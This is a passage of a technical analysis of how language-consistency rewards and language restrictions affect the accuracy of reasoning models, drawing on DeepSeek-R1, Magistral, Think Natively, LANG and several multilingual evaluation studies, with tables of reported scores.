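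Comparing Dev3 with Dev1 partly tests DeepSeek's explanation. Both are DeepSeek-V3-Base after fine-tuning alone, but Dev3 was trained on about 800,000 samples and Dev1 on thousands. Dev3 scored 19.1 points higher on AIME, 19.3 higher on CNMO and 5.1 higher on GPQA. DeepSeek had filtered Dev3's reasoning samples for readability, so if the readable style had held Dev1 back, Dev3 should have scored poorly too. Instead, it scored slightly higher than R1-Zero on AIME. Dev3's reasoning samples may also have been better, since they came from Dev2, after another round of reinforcement learning. Even so, a shortage of good examples explains the results better than a general penalty for writing readably.

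Another experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* gives similar evidence. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without readable examples, and fine-tuned another on the 800,000 samples. The first scored 47.0% on AIME, 55.0% on GPQA and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, and the second scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%. So a model of this size trained on text selected for readability can score well above one trained without that constraint. The result doesn't show that readable reasoning is better, because the second model also learned from a much stronger one.

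The table only partly supports DeepSeek's January 2025 claim that its readable pattern of reasoning outperformed R1-Zero. The claim holds for Dev1 in competitive programming, but not on AIME, CNMO or GPQA. The readable model led on AIME only after the later stages, and it never led on CNMO or GPQA.

### The gaps on CNMO and GPQA

R1 finished 9.3 points below R1-Zero on CNMO and 4.3 points below it on GPQA. These gaps are the best candidates in the table for a lasting loss of accuracy from making the model's reasoning readable. Both appeared when DeepSeek switched to readable examples, and three further stages of training did not close them. DeepSeek marks R1-Zero's scores on these two benchmarks as statistically significant at the 1% level, but doesn't say in the *Nature* paper's note on the table which scores the test compared. This kind of test can't show whether a second training run would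 have given the same result.

The other mathematics results make it hard to believe that readable reasoning lowers accuracy in mathematics generally. AIME and CNMO are both mathematics competitions for secondary-school students, so if readable reasoning seriously hurt accuracy in competition mathematics, R1 should have scored lower on both. Instead, it scored 1.9 points higher on AIME, and 1.4 points higher on MATH-500. CNMO 2024 is also a single year's competition, so a few problems could account for much of the gap.

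Language might explain why CNMO is different. If DeepSeek posed the CNMO problems in Chinese, the language reward pushed R1 to reason about them in Chinese, while R1-Zero was free to use English. R1-Zero also beat R1 on all three Chinese-language benchmarks that DeepSeek reports, though by only 0.3, 1.0 and 2.7 points. The largest of these gaps, on a test of factual knowledge called Chinese SimpleQA, probably has nothing to do with reasoning. DeepSeek says that safety training made R1 refuse some questions, and that R1 could have scored over 70% without it, compared with R1-Zero's 66.4%. The later training stages may also have changed other scores in the table for reasons unrelated to readability.

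R1 also received less training than R1-Zero. It used about 41,000 GPU hours, plus another 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data, while R1-Zero used about 101,000. DeepSeek also limited R1's outputs to half the length it allowed R1-Zero late in training, when R1-Zero's accuracy jumped. A model with less training and shorter outputs could easily score a few points lower on hard problems, regardless of how it wrote.

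The choice of training questions may also have affected GPQA scores. Science made up about a quarter of DeepSeek's reasoning prompts for reinforcement learning, but only 10,124 of the 804,745 samples (1.3%) in the later fine-tuning set. This could help explain why R1 did not catch up after Dev2, but not why Dev2 was already 5.1 points behind, because that fine-tuning came later. The shorter run of reinforcement learning and the requirement to reason in one language remain possible reasons for that gap.

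The size of the GPQA gap also depends on the version of the report. DeepSeek reported a GPQA score of 73.3% for R1-Zero in January 2025 and 75.8% in the *Nature* version, while R1's score was 71.5% in both, so the gap grew from 1.8 points to 4.3. R1-Zero's AIME score changed even more between versions, which cut R1's lead there from 8.8 points to 1.9. Differences of a few points between these models are no larger than the differences between two published measurements of the same model.

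The readable models did better than R1-Zero in competitive programming. Before receiving any reinforcement learning, Dev1 beat R1-Zero by 7.5 points on LiveCodeBench. R1 finished 15.9 points ahead, with a Codeforces rating 585 points higher. On two software engineering tests, SWE-bench Verified and Aider-Polyglot, Dev1 was 3.6 and 5.5 points behind R1-Zero, but R1 finished ahead on both. It would be unsafe to attribute either R1's lead in coding or the loss on CNMO to readable reasoning. DeepSeek had collected 7,655 competitive programming problems from two websites while building its cold-start data, and more than a quarter of the later fine-tuning samples were about code. R1 was also much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, which helps on any test where a correct program in the wrong format scores zero.

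The coding scores also show how little the full table reveals about the language reward. In the 7B ablation, the reward slightly lowered coding performance, but the large model's coding scores improved at every stage after Dev1, including the one that introduced the reward. Other changes in the pipeline had effects many times larger than the one the ablation was designed to detect. The ablation is therefore better evidence of the reward's effect on accuracy, despite its small model. The checkpoint table is more useful for judging the effect of readable examples. A model trained on many of them matched R1-Zero on AIME but scored lower on CNMO, though the table doesn't show how much of that gap comes from readability.

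### Language rewards in other training reports

Mistral's experience broadly agrees with DeepSeek's. *Magistral* reports that the translated problems and the bonus of 0.1 were enough to make the model follow the user's language with little mixing, "while maintaining performance on reasoning tasks". Mistral also found that the model could reason in languages outside the six used for the translated problems. *Magistral* gives no measured comparison for the claim about performance, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed or seemed too small to mention. The result is better evidence that a weak reward is enough to keep a model in one language, because a model that maximised its reward would have kept mixing languages if mixing had raised its expected reward by far more than 0.1.

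Other developers have used language rewards of different strengths. *FEVO* (2025) describes a model for financial questions that received 2.0 for a correct answer and lost 1.5 for a wrong one, with a separate reward based on the percentages of Chinese and English tokens, meant to keep the response in either Chinese or English. *Think Natively* (2025) deducted one point if a language detector found anything but the language of the question in the reasoning or the answer. A single detected lapse drew the same penalty as reasoning entirely in the wrong language, so the model gained nothing by mixing languages less unless it stopped completely. DeepSeek's reward, by contrast, rises with each foreign word the model replaces.

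*Think Natively* also added a reward for aligning the reasoning with an English chain of thought, which served as a "reliable teacher". This makes the language penalty's effect on accuracy harder to estimate, because the extra reward is meant to make reasoning in the required language more accurate and could offset a loss from the penalty. If accuracy held steady under both, the penalty might not have reduced it, or the alignment reward might have made up for the reduction.

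*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives its reward weights, which DeepSeek's ablation does not. It trained a model to produce text in languages with little training data, with a weight of 1.5 on similarity in meaning to a reference text and 1.0 on language consistency. An ideal optimiser would therefore give up at most two-thirds of a point of similarity for each point of consistency. The consistency check looks only at which writing systems appear, so it can detect Chinese characters in a Tibetan sentence but could not tell French from English. The researchers added the check because rewarding meaning alone could favour mixed-language outputs. Their similarity score came from a multilingual model, which may rate a sentence highly for having the right meaning in the wrong language. In that setting, the language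 reward corrects a flaw in the main reward, so its effect on the similarity score would be a poor guide to how much it reduces quality.

*R3S* (2026) has the strictest of these designs. When the model reasons in a target language, a correct answer earns 1 only if the reasoning and the answer are both in that language, the format is right and the text doesn't degenerate into repetition. A wrong answer that meets the same conditions earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0. A correct answer with its reasoning in the wrong language therefore earns less than a wrong answer that meets the conditions. DeepSeek adds its rewards together, so the correct answer would at least tie under its design.

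This conditional reward would make for a more revealing ablation than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's reward lets a model keep its most useful foreign passages, so the measured loss in accuracy doesn't include the effect of removing them. Under the conditional reward, an output that fails the language check gets no reward, however much its foreign passages help, so the drop in accuracy would come closer to the full effect of staying in one language. The measurement would still be inexact, because *R3S* checks the language with langdetect, a standard program that estimates which language a text is in, and such a program can classify a long English text as English even if it contains a few words of Chinese. If the most valuable foreign words are also the rarest, the model could keep them without losing the reward.

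## Training experiments that require a language the model reasons in less well

DeepSeek's language reward kept its models in English or Chinese, and they reasoned well in both. A model that has to reason in a weaker language loses more accuracy, because it could solve more problems by switching to a stronger one. In *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), a small model trained on Ukrainian problems lost 8.4 points of accuracy when a language reward stopped it from switching to English. Later work has recovered much of this kind of loss by training models better in the weaker languages, so part of the loss may come from how the models were trained.

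### Cross-lingual collapse

The researchers used GPT-4o to translate GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, into Ukrainian, Thai, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. They then trained three models on each translation with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. OLMo-2 (1 billion parameters) had previously been trained mostly on English text, while Llama-3.2 (3 billion) and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion) had been trained on more languages. To find the target-language word ratio, a program removed the formulas and sorted the remaining words by script. It counted words in Latin letters as English, so a heading such as "Step 1" lowered the ratio for a chain of thought that was otherwise in Korean.

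Llama's accuracy on Ukrainian problems rose from 53.8% to 70.9%, while its Ukrainian word ratio fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. (An appendix implies a starting ratio of 97.9%, but 82.9% fits better with the 16.0% of words the program counted as English.) Both changes happened mostly between steps 100 and 250. The researchers use the term cross-lingual collapse for this pattern, in which accuracy rises while the chain of thought moves into the language that dominated the model's original training.

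Seven of the fifteen runs collapsed, ending with a target-language ratio below 15%. They were Llama's Ukrainian run, Qwen's Thai run and all five OLMo runs. The other eight stayed above 80%. Accuracy rose in all fifteen, and Llama gained 16.3 points in Thai while still writing 84% of its words in Thai. A large gain can therefore come from practice alone, and switching to English probably accounts for only part of Llama's 17.1-point gain in Ukrainian.

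The same split appeared in larger models. OLMo-2 with 7 billion parameters switched almost entirely to English on both Chinese and Korean problems, while Llama-3.1 with 8 billion kept more than 90% of its words in the required language. The researchers also gave OLMo-2 each test problem once in English and once in Chinese, before and after training on Chinese problems. The model learned to apply its English reasoning to Chinese questions. The share of problems it solved only when they were in English fell from 35.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4% to 79.7%.

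### How correct English answers take over

A language model picks its words partly at random, so a model given a question in Korean will occasionally start its reasoning in English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives an example from Qwen's training, a Korean question about the ages of two brothers. One sampled response reasoned in Korean and another in English. Both reached the correct total of 32 and earned the full reward.

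If the two languages were equally reliable, training would favour neither on average. But suppose a model samples ten answers to each Ukrainian question, eight in Ukrainian and two in English, and that four of the Ukrainian answers and both English ones are correct. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.82 and each wrong one −1.22. The average advantage is +0.82 for the English answers and −0.20 for the Ukrainian ones. GRPO therefore raises the probability of the words in the English answers, including the opening words that set the language. The next group of samples contains more English, and the process repeats.

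The push towards English is weak while English answers are rare. By the $p(1-p)$ rule, it is about a twenty-fifth as strong when 1% of answers are in English as when 50% are. This would explain why Llama's language changed little for 100 steps and then flipped within the next 150.

The amount of English each model wrote before training, found by subtracting the reported changes from the final scores, also helps to explain which runs collapsed. All seven runs that collapsed began with more than 5% English words, and none of the four that began with less than 3% collapsed. Qwen solved 73.9% of English problems before training but only 34.8% of Ukrainian ones, so it had much to gain from English. Yet it began with only 0.7% English words on Ukrainian problems and finished with 99.3% of its words in Ukrainian. Llama's gap with English was larger for Korean (33 points) than for Ukrainian (26 points),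 but it used half as much English on Korean problems and did not collapse there. These word counts are a rough guide, since some of the English was headings and technical terms inside Ukrainian or Korean reasoning, but they suggest that a large gap in ability leads to drift only if the model tries the better language often enough during training.

### What it cost to keep Llama in Ukrainian

The researchers tried several ways to prevent the Ukrainian collapse. The first followed DeepSeek's design and added the proportion of Ukrainian words, weighted by 0.5, to the accuracy reward. The second gave a flat bonus of 0.5 to any answer of more than ten words that was at least half in Ukrainian. The third discarded samples that were at least half in English and drew new ones.

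They also made sampling less random by lowering top-p, which stops the model from choosing its least likely words, and temperature, which makes likely words even more likely. Finally, they added problems in other languages to the training set.

| Llama-3.2 3B on Ukrainian problems | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Ukrainian words on GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.8 | 82.9 | 35.6 |
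| Accuracy reward only | 70.9 | 0.3 | 47.6 |
| Language reward, proportional | 62.5 | 81.6 | not reported |
| Language reward, flat bonus | 62.1 | 85.0 | not reported |
| English samples discarded | 63.8 | 88.0 | not reported |
| Top-p lowered to 0.8 | 64.2 | 81.9 | 35.8 |
| Top-p lowered to 0.6 | 63.5 | 80.6 | 36.1 |
| Temperature lowered to 0.8 | 65.6 | 81.2 | 37.4 |
| Ukrainian and Korean problems | 72.1 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
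| Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems | 63.5 | 79.6 | 33.2 |

The proportional reward reduced Llama's gain on GSM8K by 8.4 points, about half of the 17.1 it gained without the reward. This measurement is more informative than DeepSeek's because the weight is known and the reward changed the language a great deal. With a weight of 0.5, an ideal optimiser would have given up as much as 41 points of accuracy for the 81-point rise in the Ukrainian ratio. The actual loss was a fifth of that, so reasoning in English improved the model's accuracy considerably, but by far less than the reward could have offset.

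Every method that kept Llama in Ukrainian left its accuracy between 62% and 66%. The methods had little else in common, so a quirk of any one of them is unlikely to have caused the loss. Llama seems to reach about this accuracy when it learns to solve these problems in Ukrainian with this amount of training. Narrower sampling could also have lowered accuracy by making the model try fewer ways of solving a problem, but the language rewards left sampling unchanged and still lowered accuracy slightly more.

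With narrower sampling, about four-fifths of the words stayed Ukrainian even though the training gave no reward for Ukrainian. The incentive to switch to English remained, but the model probably wrote too few complete English answers for GRPO to reinforce.

The losses were larger on the harder problems of MATH-500, which Llama had not trained on. With narrower sampling, Llama scored at most 1.8 points above its starting accuracy, and after the four-language mix it scored 2.4 points below. Training on school arithmetic in Ukrainian seems to have helped little with harder problems in Ukrainian, so nearly all of the 12-point gain in the collapsed run probably came from switching to English.

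### Harder problems and the switch to English

Qwen barely drifted when it trained on Korean arithmetic. After 2,000 steps it still wrote 94.0% of its words in Korean on GSM8K and 86.5% on MATH-500. The researchers then repeated the training with about 7,000 harder problems added, also in Korean. This time it switched to English:

| Qwen-2.5 1.5B after 2,000 steps | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Korean words on GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Korean words on MATH-500 (%) |
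|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic only | 43.1 | 94.0 | 27.1 | 86.5 |
| Harder problems added | 47.5 | 14.5 | 46.7 | 2.1 |

The researchers argue that harder problems widen the gap between reasoning in English and reasoning in Korean, so correct English answers stand out more during training. The results on the two tests fit this account. The model trained only on arithmetic scored higher on English questions than on Korean ones, by 32 points on GSM8K and 27 on MATH-500. Adding harder problems and switching to English raised its accuracy on Korean questions by 19.6 points on MATH-500 but only 4.4 on GSM8K. One likely reason is that the model has to understand a word problem in Korean whatever language it reasons in, while a competition problem consists largely of formulas and demands more reasoning. The gap between scores on English and Korean questions can therefore greatly overstate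 what a model gains by changing only the language of its reasoning.

Some of the 19.6 points may have come from the harder mathematics the second model also practised on, rather than from its switch to English. In a partial control reported in an appendix, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on worked solutions in Korean, with and without the harder problems. Adding those problems raised MATH-500 accuracy from 24.0% to 30.9%, and about 94% of the words were still Korean. If harder practice also adds about 7 points in reinforcement learning, the switch to English accounts for roughly 13. A GRPO run on the harder problems with a language reward would have tested this directly, but the study reports none.

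The language reward only slightly lowered Qwen's score on the Korean part of Global MMLU-Lite, a test of general knowledge. Qwen scored 31.5% after training on Korean arithmetic without the reward and 31.0% with it. But the model had not collapsed even without the reward, which raised the Korean ratio only from 71.6% to 75.2%. The version that had switched to English after harder training scored 33.4%. All three scores are also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could not show much difference.

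### Accuracy costs across ten languages

*Think Natively* lets readers compare how much accuracy one model loses under a language rule in each of ten languages. Its experiments include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek used in its own ablation, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family. The researchers first fine-tuned each model on about 20,000 correct solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, then trained it with GRPO on problems in those five languages.

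The researchers trained one version of the 1.5B model with a reward for correct answers alone, and another with a reward that also enforced the paper's strict language rule. Under that rule, a correct English solution to a Korean problem scored lower than a wrong Korean one. They tested both versions on MMATH, a set of 374 competition problems in ten languages. The table below shows accuracy, counted regardless of the answer's language, and consistency, the share of responses entirely in the question's language.

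| Language of the question | Accuracy, correctness reward only (%) | Accuracy, with language rule (%) | Accuracy cost (points) | Change in consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 48.45 | 45.01 | 3.4 | 55 → 91 |
| English | 55.36 | 51.87 | 3.5 | 100 → 99 |
| Spanish | 53.83 | 43.26 | 10.6 | 0 → 99 |
| Portuguese | 52.58 | 41.34 | 11.2 | 0 → 100 |
| French | 54.52 | 39.45 | 15.1 | 0 → 99 |
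| Vietnamese | 47.70 | 31.11 | 16.6 | 0 → 100 |
| Arabic | 45.09 | 27.99 | 17.1 | 0 → 74 |
| Thai | 41.58 | 23.59 | 18.0 | 0 → 100 |
| Japanese | 51.12 | 30.48 | 20.6 | 0 → 99 |
| Korean | 50.15 | 23.75 | 26.4 | 0 → 98 |

Accuracy falls more when the model reasons much worse in the required language than in the best language available. On questions in eight of the languages, the version trained only for correctness never used the question's language throughout, and it scored between 42% and 55%. When the language rule stopped the model from using other languages, accuracy fell most in the languages it handles worst.

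The English and Chinese results are the ones relevant to DeepSeek's experiment. The model already answered English questions in English, so the language rule could hardly change how it answered them, and the 3.5 points it lost there must have another cause, perhaps that it spent its training reasoning in other languages. The model lost no more on Chinese questions than on English ones, even though the share of responses entirely in Chinese rose by 36 points. Having to reason in Chinese therefore seems to carry almost no penalty for a model of this family, so the small loss in DeepSeek's ablation is to be expected. The comparison is indirect, since neither Chinese nor English was among the languages used for reinforcement learning, and the researchers chose the best of many checkpoints for each version.

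The rule also lowered accuracy less in the larger model. Across the five training languages, accuracy fell by 18.3 points in the 1.5B model, from 50.0% to 31.7%, and by 10.4 points in the 7B model, from 65.9% to 55.6%.

These experiments measure how strongly training favors a language in which the model already reasons well. English has the advantage in the Korean runs because the model has learned mathematics from a great deal of English text. An unreadable private notation would start without that advantage because it would have to develop during reinforcement learning. The 26-point drop in accuracy from requiring Korean is therefore not an estimate of what a model would gain by abandoning readable English.

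#### A bonus too small to matter

The researchers also tested a softer reward modelled on Mistral's, with 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for consistent language. With these weights, the model gets a higher expected reward by staying in the required language only if switching to English would raise its chance of a correct answer by less than about 11 percentage points. For the 1.5B model, reasoning in the required language instead of English lowered accuracy by between 11.2 points (Portuguese) and 26.4 points (Korean) across the five training languages. As expected from these figures, the model produced no consistent responses in any of the five.

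The 7B model behaved less predictably. It stayed almost entirely in French and Portuguese, where its accuracy was 8 and 5 points below that of the version trained only for correctness, and it stopped using Korean completely. It stayed in Japanese and Thai about 90% of the time, although an ideal optimiser would have switched to English, which would have raised its accuracy by 19 and 16 points. As with Qwen in Ukrainian, the model may have reasoned in English too rarely for training to reinforce it. Mistral found that the same bonus was enough to keep its model in the user's language, but that result evidently doesn't apply to models with larger gaps between languages.

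### Better training in the weaker language

The full method in *Think Natively*, called M-Thinker, tries to narrow the gap. It keeps the strict rule and increases the reward for a correct answer by up to 1, according to how many of the intermediate results match those in one of the model's own correct English solutions. The method also selects problems that the model solves in some attempts but not all, and it repeats the selection and training for a second round. Average accuracy across the five training languages shows what each step added:

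| Accuracy in the five training languages (%) | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, mostly not in the required language | 34.8 | 58.6 |
| Correctness reward only | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| Strict language rule | 31.7 | 55.6 |
| Language rule and reward for matching English | 35.6 | 57.2 |
| The same after a second round | 42.7 | 63.7 |

After two rounds of training, both models were more accurate than the originals and answered in the required language at least 98% of the time. The researchers conclude that their method mitigates the trade-off between consistency and accuracy. This is true relative to the original models, which is the comparison that matters to someone who wants a better Korean model. But the incentive to drift depends on how training that requires the language compares with equally good training that does not. After one round, M-Thinker trailed the version trained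 only for correctness by 14.4 points at 1.5B and 8.7 at 7B. The second round cut these gaps to 7.3 and 2.3, but the version trained only for correctness had no second round and might also have improved with one.

The results still show that much of the initial accuracy loss came from the training recipe. At 7B, the language rule first lowered accuracy by 10.4 points, and a reward for matching English solutions, together with more training, recovered 8.1 of them. The languages were the same throughout, so the model's ability in them must have been improvable. The reward helped only when the model had to work in its weaker languages. Without the language rule, the 1.5B model scored 50.2% with the reward and 50.0% without it.

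The consistency figures are somewhat too high because the language detector missed some switches between languages. Human reviewers checked 20 responses per language and found mixed languages in 29% of the 1.5B model's responses and 7% of the 7B model's. The 1.5B model's rate was 80% in Arabic and 55% in Thai, but zero in English and Chinese. The measured loss of accuracy may therefore be a little too low.

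M-Thinker did less well with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a newer model. Before the extra training, the model never answered entirely in the required language in any of the five training languages, and it scored 77.5%. After one round of M-Thinker, it answered in the required language 99.7% of the time, but its score fell to 71.6%. The researchers suggest that Qwen3 had already learned to translate a question into English, reason in English and translate the answer back, and that their method disrupted this approach. If so, the drop reflects how much practice the model had in English as well as any difficulty in the other languages.

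#### Hints that fade during training

A strict language rule can also slow learning. If a model rarely solves hard problems in Swahili, all its Swahili samples for a question may fail, leaving GRPO no successful attempt to reinforce. Training without the rule avoids this problem, since the model can succeed in English. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from having too few successes to learn from.

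In *LANG*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason in a required language by giving it hints from a worked solution in that language. At the start of training, the prompt included the whole solution, written by DeepSeek-R1 and translated. The prompt then included less and less of it, following a cosine curve, until the model had to solve the problem alone. The hints disappeared earlier for languages in which the model succeeded often and later for the rest. The model earned a reward of 1 if the language, format and answer were all correct, and 0 otherwise.

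The gradual removal matters because when the researchers left a fixed portion of the solution in every prompt, the model earned more reward in training but did worse and gave repetitive answers on tests without hints.

In the main results, an answer counts only if it is correct and entirely in the required language. On MMATH, Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.0% before training, although 23.8% of its answers were correct regardless of language. Ordinary GRPO with a language requirement raised the score to 26.3%, and LANG raised it to 28.6%, so both trained models solved more problems in the required language than the original model had solved regardless of language. On PolyMath, which covers 18 languages and gives more weight to harder problems, GRPO scored 13.9% and LANG 15.6%, compared with 13.5% for the original model regardless of language.

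Fan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 24.1% on MMATH across four models. In absolute terms, Qwen2.5-7B improved by 2.3 percentage points over GRPO with a language requirement. Averaged over both tests, the relative gain was 41.1% for Llama-3.1 8B but only 4.9% for Qwen2.5-32B, perhaps because the larger model already found enough correct solutions without hints.

It is harder to tell whether LANG eliminates the accuracy loss entirely. The model trained only for correctness answered 30.9% of the English MMATH problems correctly, a rough estimate of how well it could do in the other languages by reasoning in English. LANG's average of 28.6% is not far below that, and its scores in Portuguese (32.2%) and Spanish (31.2%) are close to its 32.1% in English. On PolyMath, LANG may have scored higher than the model trained only for correctness. Fan and colleagues say that correctness-only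 training raised accuracy there by 9%, which would mean about 14.7% if they measured the gain against the original model. But LANG also had help from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language requirement. A fair test would give the same kind of hints in English to a model free to reason in any language.

Part of the accuracy lost by reasoning in a weaker language thus comes from too little practice, and better training can reduce that loss. The pressure to switch languages is more persistent, and a model may switch entirely for an accuracy advantage that better training would have made small. When Fan and colleagues kept the hints but removed the language requirement from the reward, the model's reasoning drifted heavily into English, even though its training prompts had contained worked solutions in the right language. In *Think Natively*, the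 7B model trained only for correctness stopped reasoning in all five training languages, although the second round of M-Thinker came within 2.3 points of that model's accuracy.

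## Restricting the language of a finished model

Researchers can also measure what a model gains from using other languages without training it again. They restrict a finished model to one language and count how many more questions it gets wrong. This takes far less compute than running reinforcement learning twice. But the model wasn't trained under the restriction, so it tends to lose more accuracy than a model trained with a language reward would.

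The strictest method is constrained decoding. At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of unwanted tokens to zero and scales up the others. If $S$ is the set of allowed tokens, an allowed token $t$ gets the new probability

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in S} p(s)}$$

Suppose a model reasoning in Chinese gives a probability of 0.90 to the English word "undefined", 0.06 to a suitable Chinese term, and 0.04 to Chinese words that lead to errors in its reasoning. Blocking English raises the last two probabilities to 0.60 and 0.40, so the model makes these errors ten times as often. Training with a language reward would have given it many chances to learn to use the suitable term.

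Prompting is less restrictive. Models often don't follow a plain instruction to reason in a certain language, so researchers write the first sentence of the chain of thought in that language and let the model continue. The model usually stays in that language, but it can still switch.

Blocking does put an upper limit on the accuracy a model has to lose. Let $A_{\text{free}}$ be the accuracy of the finished model, $A_{\text{blocked}}$ its accuracy with other languages blocked, and $A_R$, as before, the highest accuracy of any model that stays in the required language. The blocked model stays in that language too, so $A_R$ can't be lower than $A_{\text{blocked}}$, and therefore:

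$$A_{\text{free}} - A_R \le A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{blocked}}$$

Real training may fall short of $A_R$, so this limit may not hold for a particular run. It also covers only the habits the finished model already has, and a model that had drifted further might lose more accuracy.

### Weak languages against strong ones

Accuracy falls most in experiments that make a model reason in a language it handles poorly instead of one it handles well. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six reasoning models on mathematics and science questions in 11 languages, first with a plain instruction to use the requested language and then with an opening sentence in that language. The table shows the average results for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. MGSM is a multilingual set of school arithmetic problems.

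| Test | Reasoning in the requested language, instruction → opening sentence (%) | Accuracy, instruction → opening sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 46.3 → 97.9 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| GPQA | 42.3 → 96.6 | 40.3 → 33.4 |
| MGSM | 94.0 → 98.8 | 70.2 → 71.7 |

On AIME and GPQA, the model often ignored the plain instruction and reasoned in English or Chinese instead. When told to reason in French about AIME questions in French, it used English 97% of the time, and when told to use Japanese for questions in Japanese, it mostly used Chinese. The 8.5-point loss on AIME therefore largely reflects how much worse the model reasons in languages like French and Japanese, much as in the training experiments with Ukrainian and Korean. On MGSM, the model already followed the instruction, so adding the opening sentence changed little and accuracy did not fall.

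Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7B model on 100 or 250 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. After 100 examples, it reasoned in Thai and Telugu almost every time and in Japanese about 80% of the time. Its accuracy still fell, and training on 250 examples recovered little of the loss. A few hundred examples can teach a model which language to write in, but they teach it little about how to do competition mathematics in Telugu. Recovering most of the loss in M-Thinker's 7B model took far more examples, as well as reinforcement learning.

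The loss also depends on the task and the model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same two kinds of prompt on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 15 languages. On questions in Yoruba, the opening sentence raised the Yoruba share of Qwen3-14B's reasoning from 7% to 91%, and accuracy fell from 42% to 20%. The 70B model distilled from R1 lost only 4 points in Yoruba. That model had mostly ignored the plain instruction, but with the opening sentence its average accuracy over the 13 languages other than English and Chinese rose from about 67% to 70%. A large model can apparently reason in languages other than English without losing accuracy on average, at least on questions that depend more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

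Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, used constrained decoding on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out which characters are which. The researchers blocked scripts rather than languages, because English and French share tokens while Latin and Chinese characters do not. They applied the block only to the reasoning and let the model write its answer freely. These are average accuracies, in percent, for three models distilled from R1:

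| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Own script only | Latin script only | Chinese characters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 |
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 |
| French | 70 | 71 | 71 | 51 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 |

Restricting the models to Latin script, probably mostly English, raised accuracy by 14 points in Arabic, 24 in Hindi and 21 in Japanese. Restricting them to Chinese characters helped in Arabic and slightly in Hindi. The unrestricted models could also have used Latin script, so models do not always choose the language in which they are most accurate. The French row provides little evidence about reasoning in French, because models restricted to Latin script could still use English.

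The fall to 5% in Hindi greatly overstates how much accuracy a model loses by reasoning in Hindi. When Wang and colleagues allowed the 70B model only Hindi script, its accuracy fell from 33% to 3%. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the same model to think in Hindi, it wrote 73% of its sentences in Hindi and its accuracy on their test rose from 65% to 75%. The tests are very different, and the prompted model could still write a quarter of its sentences in another language. Even so, much of the drop on the puzzles probably came from blocking other scripts.

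Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause of mixing. They used the logit lens, which converts the activity in each intermediate layer into the token that layer would predict. While the 70B model worked on Hindi puzzles, most layers predicted mainly Latin-script tokens, and Hindi script appeared only in the final layers. As the puzzles got harder, the share of Latin script rose both inside the model and in its written reasoning. For Arabic and Hindi puzzles, the correlations between each script's internal and written shares across difficulty levels ranged from 0.72 to nearly 1.

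Some of this agreement is automatic, since the final layers determine which token the model writes. Each correlation is also based on only seven levels of difficulty. But the result fits the idea that these models fall back on English, the language they learned best, because they already do much of their processing in a form close to it.

### Mixing two strong languages

The losses in Hindi, Japanese and Korean show little about a model's incentive to leave English. A more informative test is to take a model that mixes two languages it knows well and restrict it to one of them. In the logic-puzzle experiment, restricting the models to each language's own script lowered accuracy by only a point in English and in Chinese. But the models rarely left either language on those puzzles, so there was little mixing to prevent.

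QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, mixes languages much more than the 32B model distilled from R1. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* reports that QwQ mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers on a Chinese translation of MATH-500 and wrote 4.3% of its tokens in English. The distilled model mixed languages in 21.2% of its answers, with only 0.2% of its tokens in English. When the researchers blocked English, QwQ's accuracy on the Chinese problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, from 90.6% to about 85%. A paired t-test, which compares the two results question by question, gave p = 0.0017, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

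Examples of QwQ's language switches suggest why a model trained to stay in one language might lose less accuracy than a finished model that is restricted to one. QwQ used the English word "undefined" in the middle of Chinese sentences, where it takes one token and its Chinese equivalents take two. It also wrote "wait a minute" in English before checking a step. Blocking that phrase may prevent the check that usually follows it, whereas a model trained to stay in Chinese could learn to begin its checks in Chinese. The researchers acknowledge that hard blocking may itself lower performance.

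The break-even rule gives another reason to doubt that English added the full 5.6 points of accuracy. With a language reward of weight 1, writing 4.3% of the words in English lowers the reward by about 0.043, if we treat tokens as words, which is only roughly right. If the English raised accuracy by 5.6 points, an ideal optimiser would keep it. DeepSeek's reward kept its 7B model's language stable with no clear loss in mathematics, which suggests that the foreign words helped less there, although that model was smaller and may have mixed languages differently.

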